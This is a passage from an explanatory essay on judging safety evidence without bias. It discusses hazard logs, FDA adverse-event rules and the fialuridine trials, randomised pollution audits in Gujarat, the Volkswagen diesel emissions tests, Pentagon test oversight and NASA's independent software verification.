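These findings support writing down the assessment and its assumptions before anyone knows the outcome, because a written record does not change over time as a memory can. For a test observation, even an assessment made the same afternoon may be too late, since the engineer already knows that the battery pack survived. The team would do better to decide before the test that any cell above 60 °C counts as a possible safety problem, whatever happens to the pack, and to write down what evidence would rule the problem out. A similar rule at Gulfstream might have required a check of the predicted stall angle after any unexpected roll.

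Baron and Hershey's first experiment offers some indirect evidence that an early rating helps. Each student rated both versions of a case, several pages apart, and gave them equal ratings 46 percent of the time. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it regardless of the outcome. A written rating could likewise make a later reviewer less likely to be swayed by the outcome, but it could also entrench a mistake. The log should therefore let people change a rating when they have new evidence, and should keep the old rating and the reason for the change.

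Another remedy is to have a second rater judge the event without knowing the outcome, as committees in some drug trials judge medical events without knowing which treatment the patient received. In the battery example, an engineer from another project would see the temperature trace only up to its peak of 71 °C, without the cooling or the energy figures. She would write down a severity and a probability, then see the rest and say whether it changed her mind. The second step is necessary because how a cell cools can be evidence about the danger. Keeping both ratings would show how much of the reassurance came from that evidence and how much from the "pass" itself.

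Researchers have tested parts of this approach, though not in a hazard log. In a 1977 experiment that Chen and colleagues replicated, Slovic and Fischhoff found that people who knew a scientific result considered it less surprising than people who did not. Asking people to explain how the opposite result could have happened reduced this bias but did not remove it. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions reduced outcome bias. Both results support using a log with fields for the reasons behind a decision and for how the event could have ended differently. They don't show that engineers would fill in those fields thoughtfully when they have many entries to complete each week.

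A test programme could try blind rating on a random sample of the entries it closed as minor. If 5 percent of those entries deserved a higher class, a sample of 60 would contain at least one about 95 percent of the time. The second rater would still have to recognise it, and an engineer who shares the first team's assumptions might not. Hiding the outcome would not have helped a rater who also believed that the G650's wing would stall only at 13°.

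## Drug trials: comparing sponsors' judgements with the full records

Drug trials keep a fuller record of problems than most test programmes do. Doctors record medical problems even when they look unrelated to the drug, so a reviewer can later re-examine events that the trial's own staff attributed to other causes. eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the current US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule for trials of investigational new drugs, defines an adverse event as "any untoward medical occurrence associated with the use of a drug", whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it.

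### Who decides that a drug caused an event

The investigator, the doctor who runs the trial at one hospital or clinic, records the event, usually grades how intense it was, and gives an opinion on its cause. The sponsor, usually the manufacturer, collects these reports and makes its own judgement.

An event is "serious" if it has grave consequences, such as death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Seriousness is separate from intensity, so a mild reaction that keeps someone in hospital overnight is serious, while a severe headache usually isn't.

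The international guideline on running trials, E6(R3), comes from ICH, a council of drug regulators and industry associations. Under the guideline, investigators should report serious events to the sponsor immediately, with an assessment of the cause. The protocol, the trial's written plan, may exempt events the trial is designed to count, such as deaths. The guideline's principles and main annex took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

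Under the 2001 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigator reports*, American investigators had to report to the sponsor only effects that they could reasonably regard as caused, or probably caused, by the drug. They must now report every serious event. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2011) explains that it is hard for a single investigator to attribute such an event to a drug.

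The sponsor still filters what goes to the FDA. It must report an event individually if the event is serious, is unexpected, and comes with some evidence that the drug caused it. "Unexpected" means that the sponsor's summary of known risks does not list the event, or lists only a milder or vaguer form. The eCFR text gives three examples of sufficient evidence:

- one case of a rare event that drugs are well known to cause, such as liver injury;
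- one or more cases of an event that is rare in the people taking the drug, such as a torn tendon;
- a count showing that a common event happens more often on the drug than in a comparison group.

The sponsor must tell the FDA and all the trial's investigators within 15 calendar days of deciding that the event qualifies. A sponsor that takes two months to decide can therefore still meet the deadline, although the rule also requires it to review safety information promptly. For an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction, the sponsor has seven days from first receiving the information. But the seven-day limit also applies only if there is evidence that the drug was responsible, so neither deadline applies to a death that everyone attributes to the patient's illness.

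### What a monitoring committee sees

In a double-blind trial, patients and their doctors don't know who is taking the drug, and the sponsor's staff normally don't either. The staff can read every case but can't compare the two groups. An independent data monitoring committee receives the results by treatment group while the trial is still running, so it can make that comparison. ACRP, an association of clinical research staff, describes the committee's task under the new guideline in its *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025). The committee assesses the safety data and the most important measures of benefit, then recommends that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial.

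Suppose 1,000 people with heart disease join a trial, half of them on the drug, and 12 have heart attacks. If doctors would expect about 12 in such a group, the sponsor has no reason for alarm. But the committee may see that ten were on the drug and two on the placebo. If the drug made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4 percent of the time. That is a good reason to watch the next cases closely, though it isn't proof, especially if the committee looks at the data every few months. The patients' own doctors could not have noticed a problem, because each attack looked like ordinary heart disease.

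The FDA's rule relies on this arrangement. Sponsors ordinarily do not send in individual reports of the deaths or major illnesses that a trial is designed to count, and a monitoring committee usually analyses them instead. The exception is a case that itself suggests the drug was the cause, such as a death from a violent allergic reaction.

A committee of this kind has an advantage over the sponsor only if the trial has groups worth comparing. In many early trials everyone receives the drug, so the committee sees the same cases as the investigators but knows less about the patients.

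### Fialuridine and the hopeful sign

In March 1993 doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a six-month trial of fialuridine, or FIAU, in people with chronic hepatitis B. Fifteen patients took the drug. It almost cleared the virus from their blood, and its side effects seemed mild for about two months. On 25 June one patient developed liver failure, and the investigators stopped the trial the next day. Six more patients became severely ill after they had stopped taking the drug. Five of the seven died, and liver transplants probably saved the other two.

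The US government asked for an outside review, which became the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995). Its committee re-examined the earlier trials, in which 79 patients had taken either fialuridine or FIAC, a related drug that the body turns into fialuridine.

Several of those patients had shown sharp rises in liver enzymes, which leak into the blood when liver cells die. Such rises would be a warning in most trials, but in hepatitis B they can mean that treatment is working, because the immune system destroys infected cells as it clears the virus. Doctors had seen the same "flare" in patients who responded to an older drug, interferon. The investigators read the rises as signs of success, and in one trial explicitly judged that they were not "serious or unexpected adverse events".

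They did have a way of telling a response to treatment from harm caused by the drug. If the enzymes rose and the virus then declined, they took the rise as a response to treatment. A rise without any change in the virus would presumably have counted against the drug. This test was weak because fialuridine suppressed the virus in most patients, and a drug that did so while also poisoning the liver would have passed.

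### Ten events and three sets of judges

In November 1993 a task force of three FDA officials, advised by an outside liver specialist, published its own review. The task force looked for any sign of liver or pancreas damage within six months of the last dose and found ten such events among the 79 patients. The investigators and sponsors had attributed none of them to the drug.

The task force's explanation, as the Institute of Medicine summarises it, was mostly that there was nothing to compare the events with. The drug's effects could look like those of the disease or of other medicines. Nobody had written down beforehand how many deaths or enzyme rises to expect. The illnesses began long after treatment, so something more recent always seemed a likelier cause. Everyone also considered the events one at a time, because the rules did not require sponsors to add them up.

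The FDA officials proposed that sponsors start from the worst case, presume that the drug had caused every such event, and then try to refute this. They applied the presumption to all ten events, without claiming that the drug had in fact caused each one. The Institute's committee reviewed the same patients and accepted only one as a clear case. Five of the ten show how the judgements differed:

| What happened | Investigators' explanation | Institute of Medicine's view |
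|---|---|---|
| Death from liver failure 11 weeks after FIAC | Underlying disease or another medicine | Uncertain |
| Death from pancreatitis after a second course | ddI, an HIV drug known to cause it | ddI more likely, fialuridine possible |
| Death from liver failure after a second course | Advanced liver disease | The same |
| Enzyme rises and severe hepatitis, then recovery | No link to the drug | A hepatitis flare, good or bad |
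| Death from liver failure with acid in the blood | Unknown, with fialuridine low on the list | Fialuridine |

The last of these was patient 4D, a 59-year-old man who took fialuridine for 28 days in August 1992 and died the following January. His liver enzymes stayed normal while his liver failed. A sample taken during gallbladder surgery, two months after his last dose, showed no more fat in the liver than before treatment, but the autopsy showed a great deal. The damage therefore seemed to have developed after the operation, which gave the doctors good reason to suspect the anaesthetic or one of his other medicines.

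The investigators still discussed the case with the sponsor, the FDA, senior NIH staff and outside pathologists before starting the last trial. The written consent form did not list death as a possible effect, because nobody had attributed the earlier death to fialuridine, but the investigators told the patients in person that the drug might have caused it. When another patient fell ill in the same way in June 1993, they recognised the pattern and stopped the trial within 12 hours. Remembering an unexplained case helped them more than a confident but wrong explanation would have. Stopping the trial still came too late, because the damage continued after the last dose.

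### What the Institute rejected

The Institute's committee objected strongly, on scientific grounds, to the FDA's use of enzyme levels. In about 30 percent of the 79 patients, enzymes rose to more than three times their starting level, and the task force counted each rise as possible liver damage. But the patients who died in 1993 had almost normal enzyme levels. Anyone who had stopped the trial because of the earlier rises would have been right that the drug was dangerous, but the rises were not good evidence of that danger.

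That mistake would still have saved five lives, so the objection doesn't settle whether the FDA's presumption is a good rule. A better argument against it is that in trials of other drugs, people with AIDS, cancer or liver disease often get worse because of their illness, and doctors will see more of this the longer they follow them. The Institute's committee thought most approved medicines for serious diseases would do very badly if every decline within six months counted against them. It also feared that real warnings would be harder to find among so many presumed ones, the same problem that the Air Force Safety Agency saw in ranking too many hazards high.

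The FDA's antiviral division, which had supervised the trials, had interpreted the enzyme rises the same way the investigators had, so the task force was partly disagreeing with its own agency. The task force knew when it reached its view that five people had died, which created a risk of hindsight bias. The Institute's reviewers also knew about the deaths but mostly agreed with the investigators. They concluded that nobody had been negligent and that no information available at the time should have prevented the deaths.

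Public Citizen (1993), a consumer group, argued the opposite in a letter to the FDA, citing a separate Eli Lilly study in which 16 healthy volunteers took small doses of fialuridine. Two had clear rises in liver enzymes, which could not be hepatitis flares because neither had hepatitis. According to the group, one volunteer spent four weeks in hospital, and Lilly told the FDA only on 27 July, a month after the NIH trial had stopped.

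The Institute of Medicine describes the same man as having been "encouraged to stay at the lab" while doctors looked for a cause. The difference matters because a hospital stay makes an event serious, and a serious, unexpected reaction to the drug had to be reported to the FDA within days. The Institute's committee thought that taking him off the drug and observing him was enough. He had no symptoms, and his total dose of 10 mg was far below the 100 to more than 1,000 mg that earlier patients had apparently tolerated. That was a reasonable medical judgement about one volunteer, but it was not a reason to delay giving the result to the doctors running the NIH trial.

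The FDA also found faults in reporting. In May 1994 it sent warning letters to the lead investigator, Jay Hoofnagle, to other researchers and to both companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Faults Drug Testers in Patient-Death Probe* (1994), the agency objected that Hoofnagle had not immediately telephoned in serious or alarming events, and that it had learned of one earlier patient's death only a year afterwards. It also said that one man, who later died, had complained of fatigue and pain near the liver for several weeks while nobody lowered his dose. Lilly and Oclassen, the earlier sponsor, denied any wrongdoing.

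An NIH panel had already praised the trial's conduct and saw no reason to doubt its reporting, but the Institute of Medicine notes that the panel did not have the results of the FDA's compliance investigation. The Institute also interviewed 19 of the patients. Three had lasting nerve damage and felt that the doctors had played down the risks, while most of the others were satisfied. The three patients' illness may have affected their memories, or the doctors may really have told them less.

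### Adding the cases together

The FDA and Public Citizen both complained that nobody had compiled the earlier events. The Institute's committee tested part of this complaint by comparing the deaths in each trial with the number that such patients would normally suffer. It assumed that 10 to 20 percent of the patients with HIV would die each year, and 2 to 4 percent of those with hepatitis B alone. The table applies those rates to half a year of follow-up, as a rough guide:

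| Trial | Patients | Deaths | Deaths to expect in half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIAC, 1989–90, patients with HIV | 12 | 4 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Fialuridine, 1990–92, patients with HIV | 43 | 3 | 2.2 to 4.3 |
| Fialuridine, 1992, hepatitis B only | 24 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Fialuridine, 1993, hepatitis B only | 15 | 5 | 0.15 to 0.3 |

Before the last trial, eight of 79 patients had died, where one might have expected between three and six deaths. Eight or more deaths would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time if the true expectation was three, and about 26 percent of the time if it was six. Whether the total is worrying therefore depends on a death rate that nobody knew well. The excess also comes largely from the first trial, where three of the four deaths were clearly due to complications of HIV that did not involve the liver.

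The Institute's committee found convincing evidence only in the last trial, and all the deaths in that trial came after the investigators had stopped it. The committee concluded that counting expected deaths would probably not have prevented the disaster.

Compiling the cases differently gives a stronger warning. In the second trial, four patients received a second course of fialuridine after the virus returned. Three of them died within six months, and the fourth had pancreatitis. None of the other patients died in that period. All four came from a group of 30 who had both HIV and hepatitis B. If the three deaths had fallen at random among those 30, the chance of all three being among the four retreated patients would have been about one in 1,000. The investigators had heard of only two of the deaths, but the chance of both being among the four would still have been only about one in 70.

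This pattern mattered for the next decision because 11 of the 15 patients in the last trial had taken fialuridine before. The task force concluded that giving the drug again was probably linked to severe damage. The Institute's committee admitted that it was concerned about the three deaths, but judged that the patients' other illnesses and medicines were more plausible causes in each case.

Those explanations may all be correct. One of the three patients had a scarred liver years before the trial, and patients whose virus came back may have been sicker than the rest. People who search old records after a disaster can also nearly always find some striking group. But someone who reads each file separately will tend to find the most plausible cause of that one death, and may never ask why three such deaths occurred among four people. A simple count by number of courses would have raised that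 question in late 1992, though it could not have settled it. A few more months of follow-up before treating anyone again might have answered it.

The present American rule follows the Institute more than the task force. Sponsors need not presume that the drug caused an event, but they must consider each new report alongside earlier similar ones, and must report a common event if counts show that it occurs more often in patients taking the drug. The Institute did support cumulative reports that included events judged unrelated to the drug, but it doubted that these would have changed the outcome for fialuridine.

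### From the full record to the journal

The fialuridine reviewers had case files, laboratory results and autopsies, but doctors deciding whether to prescribe a drug usually have only a journal article, written by people who chose which events to mention.

Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies of Health Care*, collected 28 studies that had compared published accounts of harm with other sources. Nine of them compared how often published and unpublished documents reported any adverse events at all. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* gives a direct comparison for 202 trials that had both a journal article and results on the US government's public registry:

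| Information given | Registry | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of adverse events | 96% | 63% |
| Any mention of serious events | 99% | 71% |
| All serious events, by treatment group | 99% | 63% |
| Patients who withdrew because of adverse events | 80% | 76% |

Both accounts describe the same trials, so differences in how safe the drugs are can't explain the gap. The registry has a standard table for serious events, while articles have limited space and their writers can decide what seems important. The small gap for withdrawals suggests that articles leave out some kinds of harm more than others. Even the registry is far from complete for less serious events. Only 13 percent of its entries, and 5 percent of the articles, listed all adverse events for each group.

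Fifteen percent of the articles reported only events that differed between the groups by a statistically significant amount. This can hide a harm completely. Suppose three trials with equal groups each have four heart attacks on the drug and one on the placebo. A split that uneven happens by chance about 38 percent of the time, so none of the three articles mentions it, and anyone relying on the articles can't add up the heart attacks. Together the trials have 12 on the drug and three on the placebo, a split that would happen by chance less than 4 percent of the time.

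However, a complete table would not have shown that fialuridine was harmful. The registry and the journal both rely on the original staff to classify each event, so a count of "liver failure due to hepatitis B" would have looked much the same in either.

### When an independent judge changes the answer

Some trials use blinded adjudication, in which an outside committee judges each possible heart attack or stroke without knowing which treatment the patient received. This takes time and money. Reviews that compare these committees with the doctors on site have often found that using the committee's judgements hardly changes the trial's overall result, which is evidence against assuming that the people closest to a test must judge it poorly.

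The result of a trial can stay the same even when the doctors make many errors. Suppose that, in two groups of equal size, 100 people on a drug and 80 on a placebo have heart attacks. If the doctors don't know who is taking what and miss one attack in ten, they will count about 90 and 72. The drug will still appear to raise the risk by a quarter, so the committee may correct the 18 missed diagnoses without changing the conclusion.

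Now suppose the doctors know the treatment and believe in the drug. They recognise every attack on the placebo but put a fifth of those on the drug down to indigestion or muscle pain. They count 80 attacks in each group, which hides the drug's added risk. A committee that judged all 180 files without knowing the treatment could reveal it, as long as the doctors had sent in the files they thought unimportant.

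Independence should therefore matter most when the judge knows which treatment the patient had, the event is open to interpretation, and the judge would prefer one answer. It should matter little for a count of all deaths, since no one disputes whether a patient has died. The cause of a death can be disputed, and the dispute over fialuridine was entirely about cause.

All three conditions were present in the fialuridine trials: the investigators knew that their patients were taking the drug, its effects resembled those of the disease, and they hoped it would work. The Institute of Medicine therefore wanted independent monitoring most where doctors could mistake a drug's harm for the disease or for a response to treatment. Yet its reviewers, who had no part in the trials, agreed with the investigators about most of the ten events. They also thought that the doctors caring for a patient were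 most likely to judge the cause of an event well. Like the investigators, an impartial committee in 1992 probably would not have known that a drug could cause liver failure months after the last dose, or had a comparison group of similar patients who had not taken fialuridine.

Hiding the treatment would have achieved nothing in a trial where everyone took the drug. A committee could instead have reviewed the patients' files mixed with those of equally ill untreated patients. The Institute proposed building a database of patients from earlier trials for roughly this kind of comparison. The committee would only have had to judge whether patient 4D's death looked like the others, without guessing what had killed him. His enzymes were normal while he was dying of liver failure, which would have given the members a good reason to say that it did not.

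## Independent measurement: parallel tests and a trial of auditors

The reviewers of the fialuridine trials worked from files that other people had compiled, but outsiders can also take their own measurements and compare them with those on record. The strongest evidence on what this achieves comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how pollution auditors worked at randomly chosen factories.

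### Auditors and the plants that pay them

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and reports to both the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chooses its own auditor and pays the fee, though the other rules look strict. Auditors need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, cannot audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for a false report.

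In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. The researchers inferred that many auditors were not taking all the readings they reported.

Together with the regulator, they ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 plants at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Because chance decided which plants went where, the two groups should have been about equally dirty and equally well run at the start. The new system had four parts:

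- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced "back-checks". They repeated a random 20 percent of the readings at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks.

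Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. These percentages, calculated from the researchers' estimates, cover eight pollutants:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
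| False compliance | 29 points | 5 points |

The false readings clustered just below the limit. For particles in chimney gas, auditors under the old system reported 73 percent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Only 19 percent of the back-checks fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit. An auditor who invents a figure just below the limit can report the plant as compliant without claiming that it is unusually clean.

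Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system than under the old one. The reform therefore changed how these firms reported and did not just attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the team measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts, and they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than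 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

The estimate for emissions is less secure than the one for false reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it falls to about 0.11 if the researchers cap the highest 1 percent of readings. The researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

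### Which part of independence did the work

Under the old system, Gujarat's auditors already belonged to separate firms and were supposed to take their own measurements. By IEEE's definitions, they most clearly lacked financial independence. The experiment kept the same pool of firms and the same methods but changed who chose and paid the auditors. Its results are strong evidence that outside checkers can be badly unreliable when the organisation they check controls their income.

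The trial does not show that central payment alone would have been enough. The researchers introduced the changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. They have weaker evidence about the individual parts. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system, but did not jump at plants under the old one. The bonus's start date was not randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. There were also signs that audit firms reported more accurately at old-system plants after a back-check on one of their clients.

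The parts probably depended on one another. An auditor with a secure fee and no back-checks could have kept the extra money and written the same report. If plants had still chosen their own auditors, they would have preferred lenient firms even with back-checks. The auditors' extra income cannot explain the change, because firms working under both systems received it and still reported less accurately at the plants under the old system.

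Duflo and colleagues estimated the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but called both figures tentative. The two-year trial was too short to show whether auditors would eventually start colluding with the people who checked them. Around 30 percent of plants in both groups filed no audit in a given year, so better auditing could not improve the regulator's information about them.

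India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Its 2025 rules on environmental audits require auditors to be assigned to projects at random, according to the legal information site TaxTMI. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries in northern India had often hired their own auditors because the state boards lacked the capacity to check them. If the reasoning from Gujarat is right, random assignment will achieve little unless the auditors' fees cover real measurements and someone repeats a sample of them.

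### Diesel cars on the road

A back-check can expose a false reading, but it is less useful when an accurate reading was taken in unrepresentative conditions. The official American test for car emissions could produce such readings, because the car ran on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analysed its exhaust.

In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) describe how they put portable analysers in three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had asked West Virginia University for the study. According to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, the university received about $69,000 for it. The California Air Resources Board, the state's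 regulator, also tested two of the cars in its certification laboratory. The results for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help to form smog, were as follows:

| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the hilly route | Not tested |

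The team had looked for ordinary explanations by scanning the cars for fault codes, of which they found none, and by running the portable analyser alongside the laboratory's own system on car B. They started the road tests with warm engines. The laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally produces more nitrogen oxides, so the road figures should have been lower if anything.

A large gap still did not prove cheating. Car C emitted ten times the limit in the hills, and car A emitted more while burning soot out of its particle filter. Car B met the limit on flat motorway with cruise control on. The researchers limited their conclusions to the three cars and did not name the manufacturers.

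WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that cars A and B were Volkswagens. After the university's study, which was done for a modest sum, the California regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency pressed the company for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but the California regulator tested them again and found that they still emitted too much. The company explained the discrepancy only in September 2015, when it risked being refused approval for its next diesel models. It admitted that its software recognised the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during that test.

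The instruments worked and the cars really were clean on the rollers, so nobody could have found the problem by rereading the laboratory results. More runs would not have helped either. Car A averaged 0.022 grams per kilometre over two runs, with a standard deviation of 0.006. A hundred runs would have fixed that average to within about 0.001 grams, but they would not have measured emissions on the road. The mistake was to assume that the figure applied outside the laboratory, and testing that assumption required different conditions. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had a similar weakness, because the pilots never faced the alarms that a real sensor fault would have set off.

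The university later used the same combination of road and laboratory tests on five Fiat Chrysler vehicles, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017).

### The Pentagon's independent test office

A weapon can also meet its specifications in development and fail in the field. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee tests in realistic conditions. Two of the reasons were M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the failed tests of an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York, according to a letter from members of Congress opposed to recent cuts at DOT&E (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Congress was also concerned that the armed services were testing weapons inadequately and that it was not getting the information it needed, according to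 an earlier statement (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

Operational tests check whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specification, as the campaign group POGO explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. Testing only against the specification is like running a diesel car on rollers instead of driving it over a mountain. The armed services carry out the operational tests, while DOT&E guides and oversees them and evaluates the results.

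The test office reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. If a programme manager lowers the rating of a known problem and so no longer needs a superior's signature to accept it, the office can still describe the problem to Congress.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it previously had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the change would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). The members of Congress who wrote in August 2026 said the department had not supplied any analysis to justify the cuts.

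The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the effects. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) allow a rough comparison of staff and workload:

| | Authorised civilian positions | Programmes under oversight | Programmes per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 89 | 265 | 3.0 |
| June 2025 | 30 | 173 | 5.8 |
| January 2026 | 45 | 173 | 3.8 |

The programme totals are for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, so they do not match the staffing dates exactly. Counts of the original staff also differ; the letter from Congress gives 126 authorised civilian positions. By January the office had regained 15 positions, which lowered the load per position considerably. With the longer 2024 list, the load would still have been 5.9. The list became shorter partly because of staff shortages. Some programmes had also finished testing, and others had been cancelled or merged, according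 to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In another letter, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that the programmes removed included a new Army assault aircraft intended to replace or supplement some Black Hawk helicopters.

A position count also doesn't measure expertise. Staff told GAO that they had to cover programmes in fields they did not know, and Military Times mentions electronic warfare as one such gap. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The staff thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They had lost colleagues and had an interest in emphasising the damage, and their concern is also hard to check because undocumented faults are hard to count. Former officials interviewed for Defense One's *Hegseth halves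 staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer.

The office still publishes evaluations. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers programmes from the F-35 fighter and the Columbia-class submarine to the military's health records system. In its introduction, the acting director writes that the office has kept its objectivity and independence. He also wants to reduce or remove the traditional separation between contractors' tests, development tests and operational tests, and to make more use of data from all three.

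This could reveal problems while they are still cheap to fix, which would address the delay that worried the reviewers of the Space Shuttle's software. But the office may do less to shape the tests and more to reinterpret results from conditions a contractor chose. A weapons test that, like the laboratory diesel test, missed how the product performs in real use would then look sound to both the office and the contractor.

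Outsiders now find it harder to judge the office's work. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The law still requires an unclassified version for Congress.

### When independent checking found little

Independent checking costs money, and few direct comparisons have tested whether it helps. In one, in the 1980s, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory brought independent checkers into two medium-sized projects for flight dynamics software. It compared those projects with two similar earlier ones on measures such as productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* concluded that the extra checking had neither helped the development process nor improved the software.

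The result is evidence against the claim that outside checkers always produce a dramatic improvement, but four projects are too few to rule out a moderate one. Even if both projects with independent checkers had done better than both earlier ones, that ordering would occur by chance one time in six. The laboratory had also built similar software before, so its own staff probably knew where to look for errors.

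*Adding Value to the Software Development Process* lists the benefits that supporters of independent verification usually claim: people find faults earlier, remove them faster and end up with a more robust product. It describes a later study, funded by NASA's Langley Research Center, that set up two development groups and gave only one of them independent checkers. This design avoids comparing a new project with an old one, but with only one group on each side, a difference in results could still come from the skill of the people in each group.

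NASA's own auditors took a more favourable view of independent checks. The Office of Inspector General's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* calls them a "critical management control" against catastrophic mission failures caused by software. This judgement concerns the checks' purpose and is not based on a comparison of missions with and without them.

The two views are compatible, because the main benefit may be the prevention of very rare disasters. Suppose independent checking costs $1 million and a failed mission costs $500 million. The checking pays for itself if it lowers the chance of failure from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need about 35,000 missions with independent checkers and as many without. A study of ordinary errors in a few projects could miss the benefit entirely. For the same reason, an agency that pays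 for checking can't prove from its own experience that the money was well spent.

A more practical test would measure whether outside checkers find faults that the developers miss. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A software manager could similarly plant 20 known errors. The developers might find 14 and the checkers 15. Those totals would be the same whether the checkers found five of the six errors the developers missed or only one, but the checkers would add a lot in the first case and very little in the second. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, however, particularly if the person who plants them shares the developers' idea of what can go wrong.

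### Three things an outsider can add

An outsider can take new measurements, reinterpret existing data, or deter misreporting. These need different kinds of access and fail in different ways, so a programme that arranges for one should not expect to get the other two.

To make a new measurement, an outsider needs the product and some freedom to choose the test conditions. The diesel researchers could test cars that were already on the road, without using Volkswagen's data. Few outsiders can get a fighter aircraft or an unreleased product unless the maker provides one. In the battery example, an outside team with its own thermometers could run the pack in a hot hangar instead of on a cool bench. If the maker allowed only a repeat of the original bench test, the team could catch a faulty sensor but might miss a problem that appears only in the heat.

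Reanalysing test data requires the original records, including those that seemed unimportant. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission found the link between cold and O-ring damage largely by adding the undamaged flights to figures NASA already had. This kind of work often costs little, and an outsider can do it while the design can still change. But it is limited to what someone measured, so no analyst could have calculated the diesel cars' road emissions from the certification results.

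Back-checks can deter false reporting even in readings that no outsider checks. In Gujarat, they covered only a fifth of the readings under the new system. If auditors had reported honestly only where a back-check took place, false compliance would have fallen by about 20 percent. It fell by about 80 percent, so most of the improvement must have come from readings that nobody repeated. The change in who paid the auditors accounts for some of this. But the risk of a back-check was also considerable, because an auditor who invented readings at ten plants had roughly a 90 percent chance of a back-check on at least one of them.

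For independent measurement to change behaviour, people must also expect consequences. Gujarat's auditors could lose a bonus in the second year, and the dirtiest plants faced closure. Managers of a weapons programme that has left the Pentagon office's oversight list have less reason to expect an independent evaluation, and they may take less care even if the office would never have found anything wrong.

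A predictable check does little to deter cheating. Regulators used the same laboratory test for every car so that they could compare manufacturers fairly, but this meant Volkswagen knew exactly when its cars had to be clean. Plants in Gujarat likewise knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day, but the back-checkers came unannounced. A test programme can keep its standard tests for comparison and also test a small random sample under conditions that the maker does not know in advance.

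## How mandatory hazard logs and reports have worked

Gujarat's compulsory audits did not by themselves produce accurate readings. Governments have also made hazard logs or incident reports compulsory for military aircraft, hospital software and self-driving cars, with mixed results.

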